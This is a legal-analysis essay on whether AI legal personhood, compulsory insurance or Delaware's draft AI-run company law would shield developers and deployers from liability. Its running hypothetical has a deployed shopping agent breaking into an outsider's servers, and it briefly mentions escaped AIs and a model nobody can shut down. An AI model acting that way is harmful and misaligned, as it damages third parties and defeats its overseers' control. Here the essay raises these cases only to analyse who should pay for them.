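In *Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences* (1992), an early and influential paper on the subject, the American law professor Lawrence Solum asked whether an AI could serve as a trustee, someone who manages property for another person's benefit. *Tool or Colleague?* notes that Solum took this framing from Christopher Stone, who had argued that natural objects such as trees and rivers should have legal standing.

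A trustee who invests carelessly has to make good the loss, and an AI has no money. Solum's answer was that an AI could in practice bear this duty if it could buy insurance against its own careless investing at a reasonable price. Solum was testing whether an AI could do a trustee's job, not looking for a way to protect its developer. Insurance also works better for a trust than for an outsider, because whoever sets up a trust chooses the trustee and can insist on a large enough policy beforehand.

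Solum considered an analogy with companies to justify legal personhood for AI, but rejected it because companies still seemed to depend on the rights and property of humans. Later supporters have relied on the analogy far more heavily.

The European Parliament made the idea famous with its resolution of 16 February 2017, *Civil Law Rules on Robotics*. Members worried that traditional rules would not identify who has to pay when a robot makes autonomous decisions. The resolution had no legal force of its own, but in it Parliament asked the European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, to consider six options. The last was to create "a specific legal status for robots in the long run", so that the most sophisticated robots could become "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause".

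Most of the other options were about money. Producers or owners would have to insure their robots, as car owners do. A fund would pay victims where no insurance existed, and a public register would link each robot to its fund and show who had contributed.

The option that would most clearly have shielded companies attracted less attention than the proposal for electronic persons. It would have limited the liability of "the manufacturer, the programmer, the owner or the user" if they paid into a compensation fund or jointly took out insurance. This covers both developers and deployers, and the robot could remain property. The Parliament insisted that victims should not receive less merely because a machine had harmed them, but it made an exception for property damage. The resolution therefore left room to cap liability for losses such as the outsider's overwritten servers.

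An agent like the one in the example would probably have fallen outside the scheme anyway, because the Parliament's description of a smart robot included "at least a minor physical support". The Oxford Martin School's *Law-abiding robots?* criticised this emphasis on bodies because a robot's autonomy comes from its software, which may be running in another country.

The resolution was also more cautious than its reputation suggests. It stated that "at least at the present stage the responsibility must lie with a human". Its annex set out what the Parliament wanted in a future law, including compulsory insurance and a fund, but did not mention electronic persons or limited liability for makers.

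Not all robot makers were asking for this protection. When a draft appeared in 2016, Patrick Schwarzkopf of the VDMA, a German engineering industry association, said electronic persons might come in 50 years but not in 10. He feared that the scheme would be "very bureaucratic" and would stunt the development of robotics (Fortune, 2016).

### Why European institutions rejected the idea

In March 2018 Nathalie Nevejans, a law lecturer at the University of Artois in France, wrote an open letter asking the European Commission not to create electronic persons. By April more than 150 experts had signed the letter, which called the idea "ideological and nonsensical and non-pragmatic" (Euronews, 2018). By June it had 257 signatories, according to *Legal Status of Robots* (2018), a RENFORCE Blog post by one of them.

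The signatories disputed the premise that nobody could be held liable for a self-learning robot, and thought the Parliament had overestimated what robots could do. Maastricht University's *The timeline of e-personhood* (2019) reports their view that neither available model of legal personality, human or corporate, would solve the liability problem. Under the human model, robots might acquire human rights. UP' Magazine explains that robots with the same legal status as companies would still need humans to represent and direct them.

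The argument about human rights is weak against a status that consists of a bank account and an insurance policy, since companies hold property without having a right to marry. The point about human representatives is stronger, but a statute would have to provide for them, and it could do so by requiring every registered robot to have a human manager. Critics of the Parliament's plan raised the more serious objection, about money, when they told Gizmodo that the plan would let manufacturers "off the liability hook".

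The RENFORCE author also argued that autonomy is hard to define. The Parliament had defined it as the ability to take decisions "independently of external control or influence", but somebody has to build every robot, so none is wholly free of external influence. Even the Game of Life, a simple program that turns squares on a grid on and off by fixed rules, could count as taking decisions. If a company's liability depended on whether its product was autonomous, the parties would spend much of the trial arguing about what the word meant.

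Mukherjee and Chang cite a 2017 opinion by the European Economic and Social Committee, an EU advisory body that represents employers, workers and other groups. The committee called a legal status for robots "not appropriate" and warned of moral hazard, the tendency to take more risks when someone else bears the loss.

The most detailed alternative was *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Digital Technologies* (2019), which the Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies wrote at the Commission's request. The group found legal personality unnecessary because the harm "can and should be attributable to existing persons or bodies". It also noted that an electronic person would need its own funds to be of any use to victims. The group expected that this would in effect cap liability, and that claimants would then try to get around the cap by pursuing the people behind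 the electronic person.

The group proposed that whoever controls a risky technology and benefits from it should be strictly liable, which means liable without proof of carelessness. Where two businesses share control, the one with more control over the risk would pay. In the example the deployer decided to use the agent and set its permissions, while the developer may still be updating the model and running it on its own servers. The outsider might have to argue about which of them had more control, but both can pay $40 million. (The group's own example of a suitable technology was robots in public spaces, so the deployer might dispute that a price-comparison agent was risky enough.)

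When technology does the work of a human helper, the group would make the operator liable for it to the same extent as for the helper. The claimant would get the benefit of vicarious liability without the software having to be a legal person that can commit a tort.

The Parliament changed position in October 2020. Its resolution on a civil liability regime for AI stated that AI systems have no legal personality and do not need it, since the harm they cause nearly always results from someone building, deploying or interfering with them. The draft regulation attached to the resolution would have made operators of high-risk systems strictly liable and required them to carry insurance. It would also have capped this strict liability at €2 million for death or injury to a person and €1 million for damage to property. If the agent in the example had counted as high-risk, the outsider's strict liability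 claim would have been worth less than the agent's own $2 million.

### Lai's proposal to shield developers

Supporters of personhood seldom say that they want to protect developers, but Alicia Lai did in *Artificial Intelligence, LLC: Corporate Personhood as Tort Reform*, a 2021 article in the Michigan State Law Review. According to Mukherjee and Chang, the article proposes that an AI should carry insurance to compensate victims, while its human creators should be liable only for egregious conduct. Lai, then a law student at the University of Pennsylvania, summarised the argument in *Encouraging Efficient Errors in AI Technologies*, published in The Regulatory Review.

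Lai thinks that both of the usual liability rules fail. Strict liability makes manufacturers pay however careful they were, which discourages innovation. It also penalises what Lai calls efficient errors. These include mistakes by systems that still outperform people, such as a diagnostic program that misses fewer tumours than doctors do, and mistakes that occur because a system has to try uncertain options in order to learn. Negligence, in Lai's view, makes it too hard for victims to recover damages, because they can usually show that the AI caused the harm but cannot trace it to a particular person's carelessness.

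Lai would therefore incorporate each AI system as a limited liability company. A victim would sue that company, need to show only that the AI caused the harm, and collect from compulsory insurance. The people behind the company would have limited liability unless they had committed "egregiously wrongful acts", in which case a court could pierce the corporate veil and make them pay.

If the law required a $10 million insurance policy for the agent in the example, the outsider would collect $12 million fairly easily, including the agent's own $2 million, and would bear the other $28 million. Proof that the developer had skipped an ordinary safety test would make no difference, because that is careless but probably not egregious. Lai writes mainly about manufacturers. The deployer's protection would depend on whether it was also a member or manager of the company.

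Ordinary limited liability does not protect owners from claims over their own carelessness. If Lai's scheme kept that exception, developers would remain liable for careless training and would gain little. Mukherjee and Chang read the scheme as also abolishing claims for developers' ordinary carelessness, which would take it further than ordinary limited liability.

The idea of efficient errors does not justify shielding developers by making the AI system a legal person. If an error was reasonable to accept in exchange for a useful system, the developer was not careless and negligence law would already excuse them, so the additional protection goes to developers who were careless.

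Lai's better argument is that the victim trades an uncertain claim to a large sum for a reliable claim to a smaller one. Workers' compensation is a similar bargain. An employee injured at work receives fixed benefits without proving fault, and in return usually cannot sue the employer for negligence. This trade could be good for a victim with a modest loss, but the outsider lost far more than the policy covers and would probably rather keep the chance to prove carelessness. A legislature could also enact the same bargain without incorporating anything, by making the developer's insurer pay a fixed amount and barring further claims.

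Other writers see what Lai proposes as the main danger of personhood. Bryson, Diamantis and Grant warned in 2017 of a "legal black hole" that would absorb human responsibilities, and Mukherjee and Chang share this concern. They would keep AI systems as property and use a system's records as evidence against the companies. For example, if the agent had logged a high risk of damage before the break-in, a court could infer that its developer or deployer should have foreseen the damage.

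### More recent versions

Katherine Forrest, a former federal judge in New York, published *The Ethics and Challenges of Legal Personhood for AI* in the Yale Law Journal Forum in 2024. Mukherjee and Chang list the essay among the arguments for giving advanced AI at least some legal personhood. Forrest describes personhood as a flexible, political concept that American law has changed many times, and expects highly capable AI to force judges to reconsider it. Her argument is mainly about how courts should regard such systems, so a judge could accept it and still hold a developer liable for its own carelessness.

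The bundle approach of Leibo and colleagues would let a society choose different rights and duties for each kind of system. It neither favours nor opposes a shield, because a legislature would also choose the liability of the people behind the system. Their strongest cases are those in which no such people can be reached. Brensing mentions two of them, an "escaped AI" that acts beyond its owner's control and an "orphan AI" whose owner has disappeared. An orphan AI with money in its own name could compensate a victim who would otherwise have nobody to sue. The owner of an escaped AI, however, may still be solvent and may have been careless in letting it escape.

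Nadia Banteka, a law professor at Florida State University, sees the liability shield as a danger and proposes a form of personhood meant to limit it. Banteka's chapter *Legal Personhood and AI* (2024) proposes a sliding scale rather than a yes-or-no answer. Most such scales give a system more rights and duties as it becomes more autonomous, aware or intentional, while Banteka's gives it fewer. *Examining Batenka's Legal Personhood Framework for Models*, whose title misspells the name, gives the example of an attack on a power grid. On the usual scale, a developer could be liable if its chatbot told a user how to disable the grid, but not if its autonomous agent disabled the grid unprompted. Developers would then have a reason to release the systems that are hardest to control. On Banteka's scale, the developer would be liable for the autonomous agent and could be protected from liability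 for the chatbot.

In the $40 million example, the agent acts without approval of each step, so on Banteka's scale it would have little personhood and the outsider could pursue both companies. That removes the worst incentive, but a model's autonomy depends partly on its settings. If the deployer turned on human approval for every purchase, the agent would become less autonomous, and the developer might gain a shield because of its customer's choice. It is also unclear why the makers of simpler systems need a shield, since a court can more easily trace a mistake to the designers when a system does roughly what they intended.

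The essay raises the different problem of a model that nobody can shut down. Its developer might owe damages for as long as the model kept running, and the model could take risks at somebody else's expense. If the developer went bankrupt, Banteka's rule would leave later victims with a claim against a company that no longer exists.

Brensing presents limited legal agency as a precaution. Nobody can tell whether advanced AI systems are conscious, and they may cause serious harm, so Brensing wants institutions that could cope with either possibility and that governments could later undo. The AI would act through an operating company with a defined purpose, owned by a human-controlled holding company that would keep ultimate liability. Brensing reports that a pilot using EU limited companies is in development.

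The design could create a liability shield, though Brensing does not want one. A parent company does not normally owe its subsidiary's debts, so the outsider could claim the remaining $38 million from the holding company only if it had promised to pay them. That promise would be worth only as much as the holding company owned, and its shareholders would have limited liability too.

### Whether compulsory insurance would do the same job

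The best argument for personhood as a source of compensation is that the victim would always have someone to sue. The victim would not need to find out whether the developer's training or the deployer's settings caused the break-in, because the agent would owe the damages either way. Compulsory insurance alone does not achieve this, because a liability policy pays only when the policyholder is liable. If the developer is liable only for carelessness, the victim has to prove carelessness before the insurer owes anything.

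A legislature can solve this by combining compulsory insurance with strict liability for one of the companies. International treaties do this for nuclear accidents in much of Europe. The operator of a nuclear plant is liable without fault and must have insurance or other financial security, and victims generally cannot sue the firms that supplied the reactor. If AI law followed this model and treated the deployer as the operator, the outsider would be sure of having someone to sue, and the developer would be shielded even though the agent remained property. The developer would lose that shield if the law made it strictly liable as well.

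Supporters also argue that personhood would create a fund for victims. However, the money would come from the same companies that would otherwise pay insurance premiums. The agent's earnings could contribute, but that money would otherwise go to its owner. A victim's compensation depends on the size of the fund and whether the victim can claim the rest from someone else. A $40 million policy would cover the loss whether it was in the agent's name or the developer's. A $10 million policy would leave part of the loss unpaid, so the victim would much prefer a liable developer with other assets.

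Insurance might not be available on that scale. The Oxford Martin School noted that insurers already worried about correlated risks, where one cause leads to many claims at once, from autonomous cars. A fault in one widely used model could lead thousands of agents to damage servers in the same week. Giving each agent its own policy would not reduce that risk, and the same insurers might have to pay all the claims.

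The case for personhood on grounds of legal certainty is more mixed. Under the Parliament's 2017 plan, anyone dealing with a robot could have looked up its fund and the limit on its liability for property damage. A supplier could use such a register to decide whether to accept a large order from an agent. An outsider who never agreed to deal with the agent would have no such choice. Personhood would also create uncertainty about whether an agent is still the same person after its developer replaces the model, and whether the new version owes the old one's debts.

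One argument for legal personhood is that fewer companies will build useful systems if one accident could ruin them. Limited liability already protects a developer's shareholders but not the developer's own assets, and a limit on what the developer owes might well encourage it to build more. But this argument supports a cap on liability, which a legislature can offer companies without making their machines legal persons, as the Parliament's 2017 and 2020 texts both show. Under either a cap or personhood, the outsider bears the loss above the limit.

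The comparison with companies is weakest on the need for separate assets. *Property/Personhood and AI* (2024) argues that AI systems do not need their own assets in the way that companies do, and that separating those assets may create moral hazard. When a hundred people invest in a railway, keeping its assets apart from theirs stops one investor's creditors from seizing the track. An agent that belongs to a single deployer has no group of investors who need protection from one another's creditors.

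*From Slaves to Synths?* (Chesterman, 2026) concludes that most legal systems could make AI systems persons but should not do so now. If a self-driving car were a person, its manufacturer could tell victims to claim from the car, which would be "an empty formality" if the car owned nothing. The paper recommends that legislatures impose strict duties of oversight and require financial security for potential harm. This would give victims most of the protection they might expect from AI personhood, provided the required security was large enough and the companies remained liable for any loss above it.

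An orphan AI is the hardest case for this alternative. If a deployer dissolves and its agent keeps trading on rented servers, there may be nobody to renew the insurance. A legislature could require a deposit when the agent is registered and let courts seize the deposit, much as they seize a ship. Personhood might help if the agent kept earning, since it could hold the money and renew its own policy. Even then, the legislature would have no reason to release a developer that was still in business from liability.

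## Companies run by an AI agent: Delaware's draft law

Even without a personhood statute, a deployer can place a company run by an AI agent between itself and outsiders. Legal scholars have argued since 2014 that American company law makes this possible, and Delaware officials now have a draft bill that would explicitly allow it.

### Software in charge of an ordinary company

In 2014 Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, described a way to give software control of a limited liability company (LLC), a common form for American businesses. A person sets up an LLC with themselves as the only member, or owner. They adopt an operating agreement, the company's internal rules, that requires the company to act on a particular program's output. They transfer the program and some money to the company and then withdraw. Bayern argued that under some state statutes the company could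 continue without members, hold property and make contracts, with no human able to overrule the program.

The last step, the member's withdrawal, is doubtful because many LLC statutes dissolve a company that has had no members for a certain time, often 90 days. The plan depends on whether the operating agreement can override that rule. It would also be an odd liability shield for a business, because a member who withdraws gives up the profits. A deployer that wants the profits can remain the member and let the program manage the company.

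GovTech reported that Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, Delaware's secretary of state, has said an AI agent probably could not start an LLC under current law because the process has "human touches". This obstacle does not rule out Bayern's plan, in which a person starts the company. Agents are already managing businesses. *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) describes a small shop in San Francisco where an AI agent called Luna has made decisions about stock and prices and hired staff since April 2026.

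Lynn LoPucki, another American law professor, found Bayern's idea plausible and alarming. In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), LoPucki argued that companies without human controllers would do best in crime and terrorism, where their advantage over human-run companies is greatest. A company would also give the software an identity, so it could trade and build wealth without anyone knowing that no human was in charge. LoPucki thought governments would struggle to prevent this because they often do not know who controls the companies they register, companies can easily switch to another state's law, and states compete for registrations.

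### How the sandbox would work

Delaware collects more than $2 billion a year in taxes and fees from companies registered there, about a third of the state's revenue, according to Spotlight Delaware. In 2025, a resolution announced by Delaware News directed the state's AI commission to draft a law to test AI agents in corporate governance. By that December, Patibanda-Sanchez had formed a group to work out a possible structure, according to the Delaware Artificial Intelligence Commission (2025).

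The Delaware General Assembly's draft *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2 June 2026) would let a business form an artificial intelligence company (AIC). An AIC would have exactly one member, which would appoint an AI agent as the company's manager. The agent would run the business, and the company could sue and be sued in its own name. The draft treats the agent as a "person" only in its role as manager, so the company is the legal person that owes damages. An AIC without a member dissolves, so Bayern's memberless company could not take this form.

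Businesses could form AICs only inside a regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial in which the state relaxes some of its rules. The sandbox would last 30 months, and each participant would have up to 24 months to finish its test. An applicant would have to be an entity organised in Delaware. It would have to describe the risks, prove that it and the AIC have enough capital, and swear that it can shut the agent down. It could also ask for exemptions from particular state laws and licensing rules, but the agency that administers a rule could refuse.

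A committee of ten voting members would decide on applications, and nobody could appeal its decisions. Seven of the members would be the secretary of state, two people the secretary appoints and four the governor appoints. The other three would be the attorney general, the chief justice and the chair of the AI commission.

An AIC could have any lawful purpose except banking. Spotlight Delaware asked John Mark Zeberkiewicz, the corporate lawyer who was the draft's main author, whether an AIC could run something as risky as a small nuclear power plant. He said "fair enough", but did not believe a company would do that in the real world. The draft would leave it to the committee to refuse.

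### When the member would have to pay

Suppose the deployer in the $40 million example forms an AIC, becomes its member, puts in $2 million, and appoints the price-comparison agent as manager.

The outsider should find it easier to win against the AIC than against a company that uses an AI agent today. Section 81-103 presumes that the agent intended whatever it did and any consequences an ordinarily prudent person would have foreseen. It also presumes that the agent and the AIC know any fact the agent can derive from its training and abilities. The outsider could therefore sue the AIC for intentionally interfering with its computers, and the AIC would have to prove that the interference was unintentional. This would largely close the gap in the law on wrongs that require intent or knowledge, but only against the AIC, with its $2 million, because the presumptions don't apply to the member.

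Section 81-303 gives the member ordinary limited liability. Beyond that, if the AIC was adequately capitalised when it acted, the member is not liable solely because the AIC was its instrument or because of agency law. Without this second rule, the outsider could argue that the AIC only carried out the deployer's business under the deployer's control, so its acts were really the deployer's. Courts sometimes accept such arguments against the owners of ordinary companies, including in veil-piercing cases.

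If the AIC had too little capital at the time, the outsider could argue that the member is liable, but the argument might not succeed, because the draft does not plainly make the member liable for every debt of an underfunded AIC.

Section 81-302 preserves liability for the member's own conduct. If the deployer's engineer set the agent's permissions carelessly, the outsider can still recover the whole $40 million from the deployer, as it could with an ordinary subsidiary. But an AIC's manager is supposed to take over decisions that employees used to make. If the agent itself subscribed to the software tool it used for the break-in, the outsider would have to show that the deployer chose or supervised the agent carelessly, and that carelessness is more remote from the damage.

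The draft also makes the member liable, however well funded the AIC is, if the member "used the AIC to engage in fraud or any willful violation of ...". A violation is willful if whoever committed it "knew or should have known" that the law prohibited that kind of conduct. The outsider could argue that the AIC's violation was willful because the AIC is presumed to know that breaking into servers is illegal. But the member must have used the AIC for the violation, and the deployer would answer that it used the AIC to buy supplies.

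The outsider would have a better chance with the exception for business outside the company's stated purpose. Every AIC must file a reasonably detailed description of its business, and the member is liable if it caused or allowed conduct that it knew or should have known fell outside that description. Breaking into servers falls outside a price-comparison business. The manager must document every action in a signed record, and the member can read all of the AIC's records, so the outsider could ask why the deployer had not checked them. If the break-in took two and a half days, as the one at Hugging Face did, the deployer would have had time to notice. If it took ten minutes, the exception would probably not help the outsider unless there had been earlier warnings.

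The table shows what the outsider could recover if the deployer and the developer can each pay the full amount. It does not yet account for the member's duty to add capital.

| What the outsider proves | Who pays besides the AIC | Total recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Only that the AIC is liable | Nobody | $2m |
| The deployer was itself careless | Deployer | $40m |
| The deployer should have known the AIC was acting outside its purpose | Deployer | $40m |
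| The AIC had too little capital when it acted, and was the deployer's agent or instrument | Deployer | $40m |
| The developer was careless in training or testing the model | Developer | $40m |

Even the $2 million may not all be available to the outsider. The AIC must usually reimburse the member for what the member spends on lawsuits brought against it as a member, and may advance the member's legal fees. If the outsider sues both the AIC and the deployer, and the deployer wins, the same $2 million could go partly to the deployer's defence costs. The draft permits the AIC to buy insurance but does not require it.

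### Customers receive a warning and strangers do not

Under Section 8003, businesses in the sandbox are not immune from civil damages for their acts or omissions, and all of Delaware's criminal and consumer protection laws apply to them. But a business can be fully liable for what it did and still owe nothing for what its AIC did.

The draft protects the AIC's trading partners more carefully. An AIC may test its business only with counterparties, defined as entities that transact with it. Individuals do not count as entities, so an AIC could not sell to ordinary consumers. Before dealing with a counterparty, the AIC must disclose that the test is temporary, that the state does not endorse it, and that the member has a liability shield. A supplier could then demand advance payment or a guarantee from the deployer.

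The outsider in the example would receive no warning, because it never dealt with the AIC. The application form includes a question about risks to people who are not counterparties, but the draft mostly leaves them out after that. Two later requirements mention only counterparties. When the committee reviews an application, it must consider whether the plan protects counterparties if the test fails, and when a test does fail, the participant must report what it has done to make sure that no counterparty was harmed.

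The required warning could help the outsider, because the AIC has to tell counterparties that the shield applies "solely in connection with a transaction involving the innovation" under test. A break-in at a stranger's servers is not obviously connected with a transaction. Section 81-303 contains no such limit, but another section makes the whole chapter on AICs subject to the rules of the sandbox. The outsider could therefore argue that the member's shield covers only claims by trading partners. The deployer would reply that the phrase describes a notice and was never meant to define the shield. The outsider's reading is fairer, because it would protect the member only against people who had been able to decide whether to take the risk. Writing this limit to trading partners into section 81-303 would be safer than leaving the question to a court.

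The shield would probably still apply if the outsider were in another state. The draft uses Delaware law to decide whether a member owes an AIC's debts, and American courts generally decide that under the law of the state where the company was formed. If the outsider were Californian, a court might still apply California law to the break-in itself. AB 316 would then stop both the AIC and the deployer from pleading that the agent had acted autonomously, but it would not make the deployer pay the AIC's debts.

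Evidence may also be hard to obtain. Quinn points out that the draft would exempt many of the records that businesses submit to the regulators from Delaware's freedom of information law. A journalist could not use that law to find out whether an AIC had reported near misses, and neither could the outsider before suing. After suing, the outsider could ask a court to order the deployer and the AIC to hand over their copies. Participants must keep those records for at least two years after leaving the sandbox, but some claims against a dissolved AIC remain open for three years after it publishes notice of its dissolution.

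### The duty to add capital

The Delaware General Assembly draft also contains a rule that could undo the liability shield. Section 81-402 requires the member to fund the AIC at the start and make further contributions "as necessary to keep the AIC adequately capitalized". Members of an ordinary LLC generally owe it only the contributions they have promised.

To count as adequately capitalised, an AIC must be able to stay in business, have enough capital for the kind of business it does, and be able to pay its debts as they fall due. It must also hold a minimum amount, set by the secretary of state, in cash or something close to cash, and its total assets must exceed the sum of its liabilities and that minimum.

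If the minimum is $1 million, the AIC in the example meets the last condition before the break-in, since it has $2 million and no debts. Afterwards it owes $40 million, so it would need more than $41 million in assets. Read literally, section 81-402 requires the deployer to put in slightly more than $39 million. Section 81-403 allows a creditor to enforce that duty on the AIC's behalf, and the outsider would be a creditor by the time it won its case, if not before. The outsider would then collect the full $40 million without proving that the deployer had done anything wrong.

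On this reading, an AIC would be far worse for its owner than an ordinary LLC, which the drafters are very unlikely to have intended. Zeberkiewicz told Spotlight Delaware that the incentive to join the sandbox was the chance to test an autonomous entity with a liability shield, and compared the AIC to any other LLC.

The rest of the draft would give the deployer good arguments. Section 81-303 frees the member from the AIC's debts "directly or indirectly, by way of contribution or otherwise". It also includes a test of whether the AIC had enough capital at the time of the harmful act, which would hardly matter if the member had to cover the damage afterwards. The exceptions for fraud and for acts outside the company's purpose would then be almost as pointless.

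The outsider could reply that section 81-303 covers the AIC's debt to the outsider, whereas the duty to add capital is the deployer's own debt to the AIC. A creditor most needs to enforce that duty when the AIC cannot pay, and the draft makes no exception for large or sudden losses. Both sides have a reasonable case, but a court would probably try to preserve the shield because so much of the draft assumes it exists. To do so, the court would have to read a limit into section 81-402 that is not in the text.

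The deployer might try to escape the duty by dissolving the AIC, which a member can do at any time. After dissolution, under section 81-604, claimants can collect from the member only the assets it received in the winding up. But the duty to add capital would already have arisen when the agent overwrote the servers. The outsider could argue that the unpaid contribution was an asset of the AIC, and that the AIC had to collect it before closing down.

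In *Alternative Entities*, a post on a blog for corporate lawyers, Jenkins (2026) reports that the law professor Ann Lipton also questions whether an AIC would protect its owners as intended.

The capital test might also help the outsider in a less drastic way, because it counts contingent liabilities, which fall due only if something happens. If a court included the risk of a future break-in and weighted it by its probability, a one-in-twenty chance of a $40 million loss would count as $2 million. With the $1 million minimum added, the AIC would need more than $3 million and would have been underfunded from the start. At a chance of one in fifty, it would need only $1.8 million and would pass. But courts and accountants do not usually treat an accident that has not happened as a liability, so the outsider might do better to argue that $2 million was too little capital for an agent with internet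 access.

All of these routes lead to the member, which might also have little money. The draft does not stop the deployer from setting up a new LLC to act as the member, and that LLC's owners would have limited liability too. The applicant must prove that it is adequately capitalised, but the definition was written for AICs and does not require enough money to cover a $40 million accident. The committee could reject such an applicant or impose conditions on it. If it did neither, even the literal reading of section 81-402 would give the outsider only a claim against another company with almost no money.

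### What a developer would gain

The draft does not protect the company that supplies the model. In the example, the outsider can sue the developer for negligence or over a defective product, just as it could if no AIC existed, and could use the AIC's records of the agent's actions as evidence.

A developer would benefit only if it, or a company it owned, became the member. An AI company could form an AIC, appoint its own agent as manager, and go into business as a trader or software contractor. As the member, it would be protected from the AIC's debts, but section 81-302 leaves it liable for its own conduct, so an outsider could still claim that it had trained or tested the model carelessly.

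Product liability might be a weaker threat to a developer in this position, because a developer that never offered the agent to customers could say it had sold nothing. The outsider would answer that the developer had supplied the agent to a separate company, the AIC. The developer would then have to argue that the AIC was separate enough for the developer not to owe its debts but not separate enough to count as a customer, and a court might not accept that argument.

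### The case for the AIC and the case against it

*Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026) sets out the main public case for the idea. John Nay founded Norm Ai, which leads the partnership developing the framework for businesses to take part. *Delaware AIC* (Stan, 2026) notes that the two people making this case were the official who would run the sandbox and the head of the firm building it. Patibanda-Sanchez would chair the committee and set the minimum capital, and has told the AI commission that a new kind of company would be "really a huge benefit to our state's revenues". Each AIC would pay $1,000 a year in tax. This fits LoPucki's point about states competing for registrations, though it does not make the arguments for the AIC wrong.

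Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez argue that autonomous software will do business whether or not the law provides for it. They say a ban would fail, and if no American state lets the software register as a company, it will operate offshore or on anonymous networks that no court can reach. A registered company would give victims "a defined target to which responsibility and damages can attach". Officials could also suspend an AIC that caused trouble, and the legislature would learn from the trial run before passing anything permanent.

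Patrick Callahan, who chairs the subcommittee that worked on the sandbox, makes a similar argument. He told a meeting in June that the investment bank Morgan Stanley was already giving AI agents access to stock trading platforms, and that it was unclear who was accountable when the agents' dealings went wrong.

This overstates the problem for an agent that somebody deploys openly. Morgan Stanley is easy to find and can pay, and courts treat a program as an instrument of the business that uses it. If the bank moved the agent into an AIC, people would gain a second party to sue but lose some of their claims against the bank. The argument is better for an agent that might otherwise run on anonymous servers with no known owner, but anyone who operates such an agent to avoid the law is unlikely to apply to a committee, deposit capital and hand over records. An AIC's name would have to include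 the words "Artificial Intelligence Company" or an abbreviation, which addresses LoPucki's worry about concealment, but people who want to conceal a program's role could still use ordinary LLCs.

The AIC has some advantages over an ordinary LLC, which can be formed with almost no money. It must meet a capital requirement, keep a record of the agent's actions and stick to a stated purpose, and a court can dissolve it if it breaks these rules. An outsider may be better off with the AIC if the deployer would otherwise have put the agent in a nearly empty LLC, but is worse off if the deployer would otherwise have run the agent directly. The sandbox is likely to attract some deployers of both kinds.

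Andrew Baker, a law professor at Berkeley, told the Financial Times that the shield looked too generous and that its supporters had not sufficiently justified it, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026). Jenkins wonders why anyone would want an entity that protects the owners of Skynet, the AI that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films. Baker's point about justification is hard to answer where outsiders are concerned. Delaware could learn how agents run companies, and what goes wrong, without limiting what outsiders can recover for their losses. Fewer businesses might apply if the deployer had to cover those losses, but a business that will not take on that risk leaves it with people who never agreed to the trial.

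James Comer, a Kentucky Republican who chairs the oversight committee of the US House of Representatives, wrote to Delaware's governor, Matt Meyer, on 26 October 2026. According to Le Fil IA's *Pas d'humain aux commandes* (2026), Comer argued that the AIC would help human owners escape liability for reckless or harmful acts by their AI, and feared that it would protect powerful AI companies and their investors. He also raised the possibility that unnamed interests were using state AI projects to shape regulation against their competitors. He asked for documents on safety assessments and industry involvement, and warned that the inquiry could lead to federal legislation restricting what states do on AI.

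Comer's main charge is partly right. A deployer that recklessly released a dangerous agent would remain liable for its own recklessness under section 81-302. The shield matters when the agent does something reckless and nobody can prove that the deployer was at fault. Powerful AI companies that own AICs would get the same protection as any other member, but the draft would give nothing to those that only supply models.

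Quinn reported on 19 November 2026 that the bill was still a draft, and Spotlight Delaware expects legislators to introduce it in 2027. Meyer's office has said it is reviewing Comer's letter. Because the bill would impose a tax and fees, it needs the votes of three-fifths of the members of each house, so a minority in either house could block it or insist on changes to section 81-303.

### Argentina's proposal for companies without people

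Javier Milei, Argentina's president, went further in a 2026 Financial Times article, calling for a "non-human corporation" run entirely by AI agents or robots. Mentat's *The human-optional corporation* explains that such a corporation would need no human shareholder, owner or director. Existing arrangements, such as Wyoming's registration of organisations that run on blockchain software as LLCs, still involve a person at some point.

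This is close to what Bayern thought an ingenious lawyer could already build, except that the state would offer it openly. If the company in the $40 million example took this form, the outsider could collect the company's $2 million but would have no member to sue for careless supervision and nobody with a duty to add capital. The outsider could still sue the developer, and could sue the founder for setting the company up carelessly. A claim against the founder would be difficult once the company had traded independently for a few years, because the founder could blame the company's later actions.

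A company with no owner could still serve as a shield for a developer, because the developer can take money out of the company without owning it. It could license its model to a non-human corporation for a fee that rose with the corporation's income and absorbed most of what the corporation earned. The developer would then collect much of what an owner would have received, without owing any of an owner's duties. In Delaware's version, the outsider can at least find a member and ask what it knew. Under Milei's, the outsider would have to persuade a court that the developer, formally only a supplier, actually controlled the company.

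## How courts reach owners and parent companies behind a legal entity

A company's owner ordinarily does not owe the company's debts. American courts make several exceptions, and an AI-run company protects its owner only where none of them applies. Suppose the deployer in the $40 million example stays out of Delaware's sandbox and puts its agent and $2 million into an ordinary Delaware LLC. The outsider would need one of these exceptions to collect the other $38 million from the deployer.

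### Veil piercing and the New York taxi case

When courts pierce the corporate veil, they make an owner pay the company's debts. The standard teaching case is *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (New York Court of Appeals, 1966), and its facts resemble those of a business that gives each of its AI agents a separate company.

A taxi owned by Seon Cab Corporation ran down John Walkovszky in New York City and severely injured him. Seon had two cabs and apparently carried only the $10,000 of insurance per cab that state law required. According to Walkovszky, William Carlton held stock in ten such companies, which shared their financing, supplies, repairs, employees and garages. Walkovszky sued all ten and Carlton personally, arguing that Carlton had split up the fleet to defraud the public. Splitting fleets this way was common. In *Teller v. Clear Service Co* (1958), a New York trial court dealt with a family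 that had spread 300 taxis over 150 corporations.

The Court of Appeals dismissed the claim against Carlton. New York lets people incorporate specifically to avoid personal liability, and Judge Stanley Fuld held that a company's inability to pay a victim was not enough to make its owner liable. Otherwise, thousands of drivers who each owned a single cab through a company would lose their protection too. If the required insurance was too low, the legislature could raise it. Carlton would be liable if he had run the business as an individual, for example by moving his own money in and out of the companies whenever it suited him. Walkovszky had not alleged this in enough detail, but he later amended his complaint to say that Carlton had done business as an individual. The state raised the insurance minimum soon afterwards.

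Judge Kenneth Keating dissented because he thought Carlton had deliberately underfunded the companies and drained their income to avoid paying for accidents that were bound to happen. Keating thought the legislature had set the $10,000 insurance minimum for owners who could afford no more, and had not meant to protect a fleet that earned enough to buy more coverage. He relied on a California case in which a girl had drowned in a public swimming pool run by a company that had never had substantial assets. The California court reasoned that owners are personally liable if they provide too little capital and actively take part in running the company.

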